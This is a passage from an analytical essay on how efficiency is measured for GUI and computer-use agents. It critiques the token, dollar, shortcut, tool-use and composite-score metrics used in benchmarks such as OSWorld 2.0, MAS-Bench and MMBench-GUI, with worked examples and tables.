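Averages per step don't account for the length of a run. MAI-UI-8B wrote 30% fewer tokens per step than GUI-Owl-7B but 61% more in total, because it took 39 steps per task and GUI-Owl-7B took 17. Ranking the two by tokens per step favors MAI-UI-8B even though it used more tokens overall, but it also completed nearly twice as many tasks.

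Wu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OS-SPEAR*, a toolkit for evaluating agents on safety, performance, efficiency and robustness, do count input. If an agent reads $I$ tokens and writes $O$ at an average step, its token cost is

$$I + 3O$$

Wu and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for measuring efficiency by step counts when users care about time and tokens. Their own figure is an average per step, measured for 22 models on 696 recorded demonstrations from static phone datasets, so it excludes any detours an agent would take itself. A user pays for the whole task, and a per-step average doesn't show that total.

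The factor of three is a rough approximation of providers' pricing. On GTA1's bill, an output token cost four times as much as an input token, and caching widens the difference. Suppose agent A reads 10,000 tokens per step and writes 100, while agent B reads 4,000 and writes 800. The formula gives A a cost of 10,300 and B a cost of 6,400. If output costs four times as much as ordinary input, and 90% of both agents' input comes from a cache at a tenth of the price, A's cost is 2,300 and B's is 3,960. The formula would therefore rank B as cheaper even though A would have the lower bill.

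The OS-SPEAR rankings also show that token count is a poor measure of computation. UI-TARS-72B-SFT ranked third of 22 on tokens but 21st on time, while the smaller UI-TARS-7B-SFT ranked fourth on both. Models in the same family receive similar input and write similar replies, so their token counts are close, but a model with ten times as many parameters does far more computation per token.

### Why tokens and dollars disagree

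The price formula that Weinberger and Hozez fitted to their bills separates four kinds of token. With input price $p_{\text{in}}$ and output price $p_{\text{out}}$, a run costs

$$C = p_{\text{in}}\,(U + 1.25\,W + 0.1\,R) + p_{\text{out}}\,O$$

where $U$ is uncached input, $W$ is input written to the cache, $R$ is input read from it and $O$ is output.

Caching can change which of the two hypothetical spreadsheet agents from the first section is cheaper, even though each does the same work with or without it. The first agent read 46,100 tokens and wrote 1,000 over six turns, while the second wrote 5,000 over two. Suppose the second read 9,000 tokens, 3,500 of them available from the cache, and that input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $8. Without caching, the first run costs 10.0 cents and the second 5.8. With caching, the first costs 4.5 cents and the second 5.4.

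*OSWorld 2.0* reports approximate dollar costs alongside output tokens and turns. The last column below divides cost by turns.

| Configuration | Output tokens per task | Turns per task | Cost per task | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 224,000 | 103 | $72.4 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per turn | 259,500 | 191 | $76.1 | $0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 150,000 | 161 | $33.6 | $0.21 |
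| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 37,100 | 95 | $25.5 | $0.27 |
| Kimi 2.6, one action per turn | 63,000 | 179 | $6.6 | $0.04 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per turn | 70,800 | 327 | $2.4 | $0.01 |

GPT-5.5 produced about a quarter as many output tokens as Opus 4.7 but cost about three quarters as much. Most of each bill must have come from something other than the reported output. Even at $50 per million tokens, GPT-5.5's 37,100 output tokens would cost $1.86, or 7% of its bill, and Opus 4.7's 150,000 would cost $7.50, or 22%. If these counts include hidden reasoning, the rest of the cost came from input.

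With the values of $b$ and $s$ used earlier, a 95-turn run would use about 7 million input tokens, or 190 times the number GPT-5.5 generated. The real harnesses may keep less history, but counting only output tokens still misses most of the cost.

GPT-5.5 cost 28% more per turn than Opus 4.7 but 24% less per task, because it took fewer turns. Batching similarly raised Opus 4.8's cost per turn from $0.40 to $0.70 but slightly lowered its cost per task, because each turn did more.

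Differences in token price can outweigh differences in token and turn counts. MiniMax M3 wrote nearly twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and took over three times as many turns, yet it cost less than a tenth as much per task. It completed only 4.6% of its tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. The token, turn and cost figures are averages over all attempts, including failed ones. A later section covers cost per success.

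Opus 4.8 with batching wrote 49% more tokens than Opus 4.7 and took 36% fewer turns, but its tasks cost more than twice as much. Higher prices, longer input or less effective caching could each explain the higher cost. The main results don't show which, because they don't separate fresh from cached input.

### When fewer tokens cost more

The most direct test of whether saving tokens saves money comes from coding agents, which read text from files and commands instead of screenshots. Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, ran Claude Code on 103 programming tasks, by itself and with three tools intended to reduce what the model reads. They started every run of a task from an identical copy of the code, randomized the order of the tools, and analyzed 2,848 runs.

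The most aggressive compressor, RTK-ML, shortened the output of searches, tests and other commands by an estimated 38.4%, but the average bill rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). A second tool, Headroom, raised the bill by 48.4%. The third, RTK, lowered it by 2.7%, but this saving was not clear on tasks reserved for confirmation. Success rates were between 96% and 98%.

Part of the explanation is that the command output the compressor worked on accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save only about 1.3%. Most of the money went on writing and reading the cache, which held the harness's long instructions and tool descriptions. Runs with RTK-ML also took slightly more turns, 4.69 on average compared with 4.46, and every turn sends the whole context again. Weinberger and Hozez found signs that the agent spent the extra turns searching again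 and running more tests, possibly because the compressor had removed something the agent needed.

The 3.3% figure doesn't apply to GUI agents. The coding runs were short, so the fixed prompt made up most of their cost, whereas screenshots and replies make up 92% of the input in the thirty-turn example above. Shortening a GUI agent's history could therefore save much more.

The risk of extra turns does apply here. In that example, leaving out the first screenshot would avoid writing it to the cache once and reading it 29 times, which saves the equivalent of 6,225 ordinary input tokens. One more turn at the end adds 6,575, so the saving is lost if the agent needs even a single turn to recover what it missed. Leaving out the last screenshot saves only 1,875, because no later turn reads it.

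### Choosing between tokens and dollars

Token counts don't depend on how slow the server is or how busy the provider is. They also stay valid when prices change, so a reader can convert an old result at today's rates. But models divide text and images into tokens differently. If one model uses 20% more tokens than another for the same screens and replies, it looks less efficient even if its lower price per token makes the bills equal. And as the UI-TARS results show, equal token counts can involve very different amounts of computation.

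Dollars put all of this on one scale, and they are what a buyer has to budget for. But a dollar figure depends on the price list on a particular date. The coding study's runs with Claude Sonnet 5 would have cost about a third less at Anthropic's introductory price, with no change in the agent. A dollar figure can also be hypothetical. Abhyankar and colleagues ran GTA1's coordinate-finding model on their own GPU but priced it at the rate of a hosting company, Together AI. Someone who already owns the hardware would pay a different amount.

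Token counts are usually enough to compare agents that use the same model and harness, provided the counts separate cached input from other tokens. When the models differ, dollars are the better measure of what a task costs, and they should come with the date and price list.

If a benchmark publishes all four token counts for each task and includes hidden reasoning in the output count, readers can calculate either measure. The breakdown of GTA1's spending makes this partly possible. If the price of input halved and nothing else changed, GTA1's average cost per task would fall from $7.87 to $5.15.

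## The mix of screen actions, shortcuts and code

In the spreadsheet example from the first section, one agent took 11 actions and the other took one, by writing a script that edited and copied the file. A shortcut like this skips the screens between the start of a job and its result. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of installing an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes at least four steps through the screen but only one with a suitable tool.

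When agents can use shortcuts or code, the amount of work done in a step varies, so two agents that each take ten steps may have done very different amounts of work. A tap may move a phone to the next screen, while a link can open a page that would take six taps to reach, and a script can change a thousand spreadsheet cells.

### Counting shortcuts

MAS-Bench, the phone benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures shortcut use directly. Its 139 tasks cover 11 Android apps, with 92 tasks in a single app and 47 that involve several. Agents can use 88 ready-made shortcuts:

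- 11 API calls trigger a function, such as opening the Amazon shopping cart.
- 70 deep links open a particular page inside an app, such as the search results for a product.
- 7 scripts run a longer routine, such as adding an item with certain options to the cart.

An agent can do every task through the screen alone. No shortcut completes a whole task, so an agent that uses shortcuts must also tap and type. The harness lists only the shortcuts for apps named in the instruction, so the agent doesn't have to search through all 88.

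Suppose that on task $i$ an agent performs $g_i$ screen actions and makes $k_i$ shortcut calls, of which $v_i$ execute successfully. The mean shortcut call count and the shortcut success rate are

$$\mathrm{MSC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i \qquad \mathrm{SSR} = \frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

The shortcut-to-GUI ratio on a task is $k_i/g_i$. The spreadsheet log had ten screen actions and one shell command, so its ratio is 0.1. The rival's ratio is undefined because it performed no screen actions.

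Redundant shortcut calls can raise this ratio. An agent that uses one deep link and then taps four times has a ratio of 0.25. If it calls the same link three times before the four taps, the ratio rises to 0.75, even though the two extra calls achieve nothing.

Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents with and without shortcuts. MobileAgentV2, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the largest gain in success rate with shortcuts.

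| MobileAgentV2 | Screen only | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35.2% | 63.3% |
| Success rate, one app | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Success rate, several apps | 17.0% | 61.7% |
| Steps per task | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| Step ratio on successes | 1.122 | 0.686 |
| Time per task | 1,365 s | 952 s |
| Tokens per task | 156,400 | 131,000 |

The improvement was greatest on tasks that involve several apps, where the number of successes rose from 8 to 29. A deep link can take the agent straight to the right page of the next app, which removes many chances for navigation errors.

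The step ratios cover 49 successes without shortcuts and 88 with them, so the selection effect described earlier may have affected the comparison. However, with shortcuts, the ratio fell on both single-app tasks (from 1.058 to 0.613) and the others (from 1.247 to 0.829). The people who set the reference weren't allowed to use shortcuts, so the final ratio of 0.686 doesn't mean that the agent navigates better than a person.

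Token use fell by 16%, half as much as the number of steps. Each step used more tokens with shortcuts (about 10,100, compared with 8,100 without), probably in part because the prompt also had to describe the shortcuts.

### Why more calls aren't better

Zhao and colleagues mark a higher call count and a higher shortcut-to-GUI ratio as improvements in their tables, but their results don't support this. In the table below, every column except the first success rate describes the agent with shortcuts. The last column compares its steps with those of the same agent without shortcuts.

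| Agent | Success without | Success with | Calls per task | Ratio | Redundant calls | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 52.6% | 68.3% | 1.05 | 0.097 | 4.8% | −18.5% |
| MobileAgentV2 | 35.2% | 63.3% | 1.95 | 0.341 | 13.9% | −32.8% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 48.9% | 58.3% | 0.27 | 0.018 | 22.8% | −6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.8% | 44.6% | 3.22 | 0.276 | 44.8% | −10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.8% | 23.7% | 2.46 | 0.170 | 33.5% | +16.3% |

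GLM-4.5V had the highest success rate in the benchmark, using about one shortcut per task. Qwen3-VL-4B called shortcuts more than twice as often, and a third of those calls were redundant. It completed only one more task than it did without shortcuts. Its step ratio on successful tasks fell from 1.27 to 0.97, so the extra steps probably came from tasks it failed.

Frequent use isn't a sign of failure either. Qwen3-VL-32B made the most calls and wasted nearly half of them, yet it completed more tasks, and in fewer steps, than it did with screen actions alone. The ratio describes how an agent works, but readers need the other columns to judge whether that approach improved its results.

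Small changes in this table may be due to chance. ScaleCUA-32B never used a shortcut, but its success rate fell from 23.1% to 21.6% when the harness offered them. ScaleCUA-7B made one shortcut call in 139 tasks and took 6.9% more steps. Random variation or the longer prompt could explain both changes, so one extra success for Qwen3-VL-4B is not evidence that shortcuts helped it.

Zhao and colleagues also marked which shortcuts were useful for each task. They then calculated precision, the share of the agent's chosen shortcuts that were useful, and recall, the share of the useful shortcuts that the agent chose. These two measures are much better evidence of skill than the number of calls. GLM-4.5V had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.56, compared with 0.44 and 0.42 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Most of the shortcuts MAI-UI-8B chose were useful (precision 0.72), but it missed most of the useful ones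 (recall 0.22).

### Shortcuts that fail or don't apply

Agents can also make their own shortcuts from earlier runs. Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds by giving each to the same agent, T3A, on 69 tasks.

| Shortcuts available | Calls per task | Calls that worked | Task success | Step ratio on successes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 43% | 0.96 | 189 s |
| Ready-made | 1.45 | 100% | 52% | 0.71 | 152 s |
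| Replay of a whole task | 3.04 | 10% | 34% | 0.91 | 245 s |
| Replay of part of a task | 1.22 | 73% | 43% | 1.13 | 237 s |
| Dynamic | 0.91 | 75% | 38% | 0.82 | 216 s |
| Made by MobileAgent-E | 1.01 | 71% | 49% | 1.00 | 225 s |

A replay shortcut repeats recorded taps at fixed positions, so it can fail when anything on the screen has moved. T3A called whole-task replays more often than any other kind, but only about 0.3 calls per task worked. Across the six rows, the agent with the most calls had the lowest success rate and took the longest.

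A dynamic shortcut stores a description such as "the search button", and the model finds that element on the current screen. With these shortcuts, T3A's step ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.82 but its time rose by 14%. The benchmark counts a shortcut as one step even if it performs several actions, which may explain the lower step ratio. Using the model to locate each element may have added time, although failed attempts also affect the average.

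The shortcut success rate measures only whether a call executed, so a link that correctly opens an irrelevant page counts as a success.

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave agents only irrelevant shortcuts on 23 tasks that involve several apps. GLM-4.5V made about 0.5 irrelevant calls per task and completed 12 tasks, compared with 13 when it had no shortcuts. Qwen3-VL-4B made 2.5 irrelevant calls per task, took 9.7 more steps and completed 3 tasks instead of 9.

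The drop from 9 to 3 may be exaggerated. In the main results, Qwen3-VL-4B without shortcuts completed only 5 of the 47 multi-app tasks, so its 9 successes on 23 of those tasks must come from a different run or setup, possibly a lucky one. The irrelevant shortcut calls are stronger evidence that the model has trouble ignoring shortcuts it doesn't need.

### Tool calls and questions to the user

MobileWorld, the phone benchmark by Kong and colleagues, has 40 tasks that combine screen actions with outside tools. In one, the agent uses a tool to fetch a project's description from the code-hosting site GitHub, then posts a summary in a chat app. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. In another 45 tasks, the instructions omit a detail the agent needs, such as an email address that isn't on the phone, and the agent must ask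 the user, played by a language model.

Kong and colleagues report the average number of tool calls on the first group and the average number of questions on the second. They also calculate a score for user interaction quality. If $s_i$ is 1 when the agent completes task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the number of questions it asks, a task that requires a question earns $q_i = s_i/c_i$, or 0 if the agent asks nothing. The overall score is

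$$\mathrm{UIQ} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} q_i}{|I| + |U|}$$

where $I$ is the set of 45 tasks that require a question and $U$ is the set of other tasks on which the agent asked one anyway. Completing a task after two questions earns 0.5, and an unnecessary question elsewhere lowers the score by enlarging the denominator.

| Model | Tool calls | Success, tool tasks | Questions | Success, question tasks | Interaction quality |
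|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.23 | 51.6% | 1.11 | 62.2% | 0.40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.91 | 50.0% | 0.76 | 37.8% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.63 | 48.6% | 0.36 | 24.4% | 0.19 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | – | – | 1.22 | 32.4% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.84 | 2.7% | 0.00 | 6.7% | 0.00 |

Qwen3-VL-32B made the most tool calls and completed almost none of the tasks. Kong and colleagues found that the Qwen models often got tool names and arguments wrong, so many of their calls failed. The top three models' success rates are too close to show whether heavier tool use goes with higher or lower success, although Kong and colleagues link it to higher success among the leading models. Of the three, Gemini used tools the most and had the lowest success rate.

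The interaction score is more informative than a count of questions. Doubao asked slightly more often than GPT-5 but scored a third as much, because it completed fewer tasks and asked more questions that didn't help. However, the score is strict. A task that needs two questions can earn at most 0.5, and Qwen3-VL-32B got nothing for the few tasks it completed without asking, perhaps by guessing correctly.

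Jia and colleagues apply a similar idea to tools in OSWorld-MCP, which adds 158 tools to the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Reviewers judged that at least one tool would make the work more efficient on 250 of the 361 tasks and that none would on the other 111. The tool invocation rate is

$$\mathrm{TIR} = \frac{n_t + n_g}{250 + 111}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of tasks in the larger group that the agent completed with a tool, and $n_g$ is the number in the smaller group that it completed without one. Despite its name, the measure gives credit for leaving tools alone when they wouldn't help.

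Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest tool invocation rate, 36.3%, and Jia and colleagues conclude that agents still use tools too little. But the rate counts only completed tasks, so it can't exceed Claude's success rate of 43.3%. Claude made the expected choice on 84% of the tasks it completed. Most of the gap between 36.3% and 100% came from tasks it failed, and the measure doesn't show whether it used tools on those. Jia and colleagues also found that agents with a higher invocation rate succeed more often, but the formula partly guarantees this.

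Dividing the invocation rate by the success rate gives a better idea of how well an agent chooses. The framework Agent S2.5 had an invocation rate of 35.3%, almost the same as Claude's, but it completed 49.5% of the tasks, so it made the expected choice on only 71% of its successes.

Access to tools helped some models much more than others. With a limit of 50 steps, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 13.3% to 27.2% and cut its average number of steps from 40 to 30. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was already better at using the screen, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3%. Qwen2.5-VL gained less than a percentage point and took 22% more steps. Offering too many tools can also lower the success rate. With a limit of 15 steps, Gemini completed 20.5% of tasks when the harness listed only the tools for the current application, but 15.5% when it listed all 158.

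### The same tasks by screen and by command line

A command-line interface (CLI) lets users or agents control software with typed commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used a CLI with agents that used the screen, on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent had the same instructions, starting states and verifiers. The screen agents could only click, drag, type and scroll. The command-line agents had to make their changes through prepared commands for each application, called skills, and could not write their own code to edit files.

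The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. These scores come from different models, but GPT-5.4 and two Claude models were tested with both interfaces.

| Model | Screen: success | Screen: time | Command line: success | Command line: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 456 s | 24.3% | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 346 s | 24.3% | 249 s |
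| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 245 s | 25.2% | 209 s |

All three models were faster on the command line but completed at most about half as many tasks. The averages include failed attempts, so some of the apparent speed may come from failing quickly.

Which interface did better also depended on the task. GPT-5.5 on the command line completed every task in the game-development program Godot, while GPT-5.4 on the screen completed 84.2%. On web tasks, the command-line agent completed only 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for the screen agent. One task asked for a four-page diagram with named shapes and connections. All the command-line agents built it directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of it unfinished. On another task, adding chapter labels to an audiobook, every screen agent succeeded and every command-line agent failed, because the available commands didn't reliably create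 the labels.

Missing commands caused much of the command-line agents' trouble. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' checkpoints. After Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair the skills, the model's success rate rose to 69.3% and its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds. The repairs used information from the verifiers, so they treat 69.3% as an upper bound rather than a fair score. Missing commands weren't the only difficulty, since GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on spreadsheets and documents after the repairs.

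Extra help made less difference to the screen agents. On 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions, including which menus to open. Its average time fell by 21%, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. With directions, the agent needed to explore less, but it still had to find the controls and operate them correctly.

### What agents choose when they can use both

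Zhou and colleagues kept the two interfaces apart to compare them, but note that real systems may combine them freely. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use both, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to correct a computer's settings. The agent changed one setting in a graphical editor and checked it with a command. It then applied the ten remaining settings by command because that was faster, and took a screenshot to see the result.

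An agent can do far better with both screen actions and commands than with either alone. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports that one agent scored 6.6 on WeaveBench with the screen alone, 11.5 with commands alone and 43.9 with both. The agent also took 23.8% fewer steps with both than with the screen alone. WeaveBench is designed for mixed work, so removing either interface may make some of its tasks impractical. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

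The mix depends on the tasks as well as the agent. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), commands made up 40.7% of that agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on the longer OSWorld 2.0. Two agents that work in the same way would therefore appear to have different mixes if one were tested on the first benchmark and the other on the second.

Models can work differently on the same tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, API or file operations. Opus 4.7 split its effort more evenly, with about 37% on these operations and about 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 did well when a task had a structured interface, but less well when some requirements appeared only on the screens a person would have used. Opus 4.7 was better at preserving information that existed only in the graphical interface.

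Neither style was clearly better. GPT-5.5 scored zero on fewer tasks, but Opus fully completed more tasks. MiniMax M3 switched between approaches the most and scored zero on 45% of its attempts. *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that switching is a cause of failure, but a weak model might also keep switching because nothing it tries works. The analysis covers one run per model and can't separate style from ability, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would improve by clicking more or Opus by writing more code.

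*HybridCUA* (2026) trains agents to choose between interfaces, rewarding them for picking a suitable one and for issuing commands that work. Rewarding a high share of commands seems less promising, because Qwen3-VL-4B's redundant shortcuts suggest it would encourage waste.

### Whether to rank them together

Jia and colleagues call it "inherently unfair" to compare agents that have tools with agents that can use only the screen. On MAS-Bench, MobileAgentV2 completed 35.2% of the tasks and M3A completed 50.3% when both used only the screen. With shortcuts, MobileAgentV2 completed 63.3%. A ranking that compared this version with the screen-only M3A would put MobileAgentV2 13 points ahead, although it was 15 points behind when neither agent had shortcuts.

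Shortcuts may also suit a benchmark better than they suit a user's work. Jia and colleagues created 72 of their candidate tools by having OpenAI's o3 write code that solved OSWorld tasks. Reviewers removed tools that were useful for only one task, but the remaining tools may still fit OSWorld unusually well. A company whose old accounting program has no API or command line needs to know how well an agent can use the screen.

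The case for ranking agents together, whether they click or run code, is that most users want the work done and don't mind how. Choosing a script over forty clicks is part of being good with a computer, and a benchmark that forbids scripts may measure an agent nobody would deploy. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed OSWorld and found that about 15% of its tasks need only a terminal. In about another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks a reasonable part of a computer-use benchmark, but warns that a higher score may not mean an agent has become better at using the screen.

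Restrictions are also hard to enforce. Epoch AI describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4 had no dedicated tool for running code but still installed Python packages for handling spreadsheets. A label such as "screen only" may therefore describe the tools a harness provides rather than what the agent did, so a benchmark that uses the label should check the trajectories.

The OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori reproduces address part of this problem with two lists. One contains only models without extra channels for code or the accessibility tree. The other contains every entry and marks those that can use coding actions, including six of the top ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in a framework called Pointer Agent, which allows code. The framework may differ in other ways, so code may not account for the whole 9.4-point difference.

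A combined list is reasonable for someone choosing a complete product, if it shows the permitted actions beside each score and the buyer's own software supports them. It is a poor basis for judging which model is better at using a screen. Step counts shouldn't determine the order in a combined list, because agents with more powerful actions can finish in fewer steps. Time and money can still be compared, with the reservations in the previous two sections.

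*CUA-Universe* (2026) runs each agent on the same 244 tasks twice, first with the screen alone and then with commands as well, and reports the net number of additional tasks solved. A net gain of ten could mean ten new successes and no losses, or forty new successes and thirty losses. Reporting gains and losses separately would show whether access to commands also made an agent fail tasks it had solved with the screen alone.

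## Scores that combine success and efficiency in one number

A leaderboard with separate columns for success, steps, time and money leaves readers to weigh them. The designer of a combined score decides in advance how much success to trade for savings in steps, time or money.

Suppose agent A completes 80% of its tasks at $1 per attempt, and agent B completes 70% at $0.40. If a completed task is worth $V$ dollars to the user and a failed one is worth nothing, the average net value of an attempt is

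$$pV - c$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. A is the better choice if $V$ is more than $6, and B is better if it is less. Any score that ranks these two agents has to assume something about what a completed task is worth. In this formula users can put in their own value, but in most published scores the exchange rate is buried in the arithmetic.

### The Weighted Efficiency Score

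Abhyankar and colleagues designed the Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) to go with OSWorld-Human, their set of reference steps for OSWorld. A successful attempt earns the reference steps divided by the agent's steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps as the person earns half a point. The average credit is then multiplied by a penalty for long failures:

$$\mathrm{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{a}_F}{L}\right)$$

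As before, $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $h_i$ is the number of reference steps, and $a_i$ is the number of steps the agent took. $L$ is the step limit, and $\bar{a}_F$ is the average number of steps in failed attempts. In the grouped version of the score, $h_i$ comes from the shorter grouped-action references.

Here is an example with four tasks and a limit of 50 steps.

| Task | Reference steps | Agent's steps | Result | Credit |
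|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Solved | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | Solved | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | Failed | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | Failed | 0 |

The average credit is 0.375. The two failures average 20 steps, or 40% of the limit, so the multiplier is 0.6 and the score is 22.5%.

Even without the multiplier, the score penalizes extra steps heavily. An agent that solves 80% of the tasks in twice as many steps as a human gets the same score as one that solves 40% in as many steps as a human. Few users would give up half of their completed tasks to save steps, unless each step is very slow or expensive.

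The formula also does not cap the credit for one task. A person needs an average of 13.2 actions for the LibreOffice Calc tasks, so an agent that completes a typical one with a single script would earn about 13 points, as much as for solving 13 tasks with the same number of actions as a person. Abhyankar and colleagues give the credit part a range of 0 to 1, which holds only if agents never use fewer actions than the reference.

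### One long failure

The multiplier depends only on failed attempts, however few there are. Suppose an agent solves 99 of 100 tasks at the human's pace and fails the last one by running to the step limit. The average length of its failures is then the full limit, so the multiplier and the score are both zero. An agent that solves one task and gives up on each of the other 99 after a single step scores higher, at about 1%.

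Solving an extra task can also lower the score. Suppose an agent solves 98 of 100 tasks at the human's pace, abandons one almost immediately and runs to the limit on the other. Its multiplier is about 0.5 and its score is about 49%. If it also solved the abandoned task, its score would drop to zero.

Abhyankar and colleagues give the same rule in their conference slides, along with a command that runs their public scoring program and takes the step limit as an option. The limit also affects the score. Failures that average 20 steps cut the score by 40% if the limit is 50, but by 20% if it is 100.

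These problems get worse as agents improve. On the leaderboard that Yutori reproduces, the best model without added frameworks completes 86.0% of OSWorld-Verified. If such an agent worked at the human's pace but used an average of 80% of the step limit on its failures, it would score about 17%. An agent that solved 30% of the tasks at the same pace and failed after 20% of the limit would score 24%. The stronger agent's failures would probably include the hardest tasks and some broken ones, where a persistent agent is most likely to use up its steps.

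A simple repair is to average the penalty over all tasks:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-y_i)\,\frac{a_i}{L}$$

The agent with 99 successes would then score 98%, and turning a failure into a success could never lower the score.

### How failures change the order

In a 2025 workshop version of their paper, Abhyankar and colleagues reported the two parts of the score separately. WES⁺ was the average credit, and WES⁻ was the share of the total step budget that the agent spent on failures, written as a negative number. Dividing that share by the failure rate gives the average length of a failure as a percentage of the step limit. The last column below shows the combined score reconstructed from these figures.

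| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | Average credit | Limit used per failure | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 38% | 14.6% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 44% | 15.7% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.3% | 13.3% | 34% | 8.8% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 64% | 7.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 12.4% | 45% | 6.8% |
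| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 15.6% | 21% | 12.3% |

The combined score only partly preserves OSWorld's order, although Abhyankar and colleagues describe it as order-preserving in their slides. UI-TARS-72B-DPO has the lowest success rate of the six agents but the third-highest combined score. The final version of the paper has slightly different figures but the same reversal. UI-TARS-72B-DPO scores 11.0% with a success rate of 23.7%, while InfantAgent scores 8.4% with a success rate of 35.0%.

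UI-TARS-72B-DPO overtakes InfantAgent partly because it takes fewer extra steps when it succeeds. It also overtakes Agent S2 with Claude 3.7, but only because Agent S2's failures lasted three times as long. Agent S2 solved more tasks and had a higher average credit, so it was ahead even after the adjustment for extra steps.

Step limits also affect the ranking. On an average failure, UI-TARS-1.5 used 38 steps, or 38% of its 100-step limit. Agent S2 with Gemini used only 22 steps but got a larger penalty, because that was 44% of its 50-step limit. Abhyankar and colleagues argue that using each agent's own limit is the fairest policy, but it rewards developers for setting a high limit and rarely reaching it.

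### Why 2.7 to 4.3 isn't a step ratio

The range of 2.7 to 4.3 in the section on step counts comes from dividing the success rate of Agent S2 with Gemini by its single-action score and by its grouped score. In the four-task example above, the same calculation gives 50/22.5, or 2.2, although the agent averaged only 1.5 times the reference steps on the tasks it solved.

The workshop version shows how much of the factor of 2.7 comes from failures. Dividing 41.4% by the average credit of 28.2% gives about 1.5, and the failure multiplier of 0.56 accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.56). For the grouped score, the two factors are 2.4 and 1.8, which multiply to 4.3.

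The workshop version's abstract gives a lower range, 1.4 to 2.7, because its formula did not yet multiply the two parts together. The body of that version gives 1.5 and 2.4 for this agent. The final version also lists shorter human references, such as 2.8 actions instead of 4.6 for an average task in GIMP. The shorter references alone would lower the score. But applying the new multiplier to the old credits reproduces the final scores to within 0.1 points, so the change in formula seems to explain nearly all of the difference.

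The 1.5 is the reciprocal of the average of $h_i/a_i$, which gives less weight to very long attempts than the mean step ratio does. If an agent takes the reference number of steps on one task and four times as many on another, the mean ratio is 2.5, but this calculation gives 1.6. The ratios in the earlier section on steps are a better measure of how many extra steps an agent takes.

The average credit alone is still a useful summary of how many tasks an agent solves and how directly. It works best when all the agents have the same kinds of action and none can use scripts. The length of failed attempts belongs in a separate column, as in the workshop version.

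### The area under a success curve

Human references are expensive to collect and hard to standardize across operating systems. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that doesn't need them, the Efficiency–Quality-Aware metric (EQA), and applies it to 719 single-application tasks and 248 multi-application tasks. The tasks cover Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and the web, and many come from existing benchmarks such as OSWorld and AndroidWorld.

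The definition puts the $N$ tasks in a fixed order and adds up the agent's steps as it works through them. Let $A_k$ be the total number of steps after $k$ tasks and $Y_k$ the number of tasks solved so far. If each task has a limit of $L$ steps, the share of the overall budget used is

$$u_k = \frac{A_k}{NL}$$

The curve $R(u)$ shows the share of all tasks solved by the time the agent has used a share $u$ of the budget, and EQA is the area under it:

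$$R(u) = \max_{k:\,u_k \le u}\frac{Y_k}{N} \qquad \mathrm{EQA} = \int_0^1 R(u)\,du$$

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks with a limit of 10 steps each. It solves the first in 4 steps, fails the second after 10, solves the third in 6 and fails the fourth after 10. It has used 10% of the 40-step budget when it solves the first task and 50% when it solves the third.

```
Share of tasks solved
0.50 |                    ####################
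0.25 |    ####################################
     +----------------------------------------
     0   0.1             0.5                 1
            Share of step budget used
```

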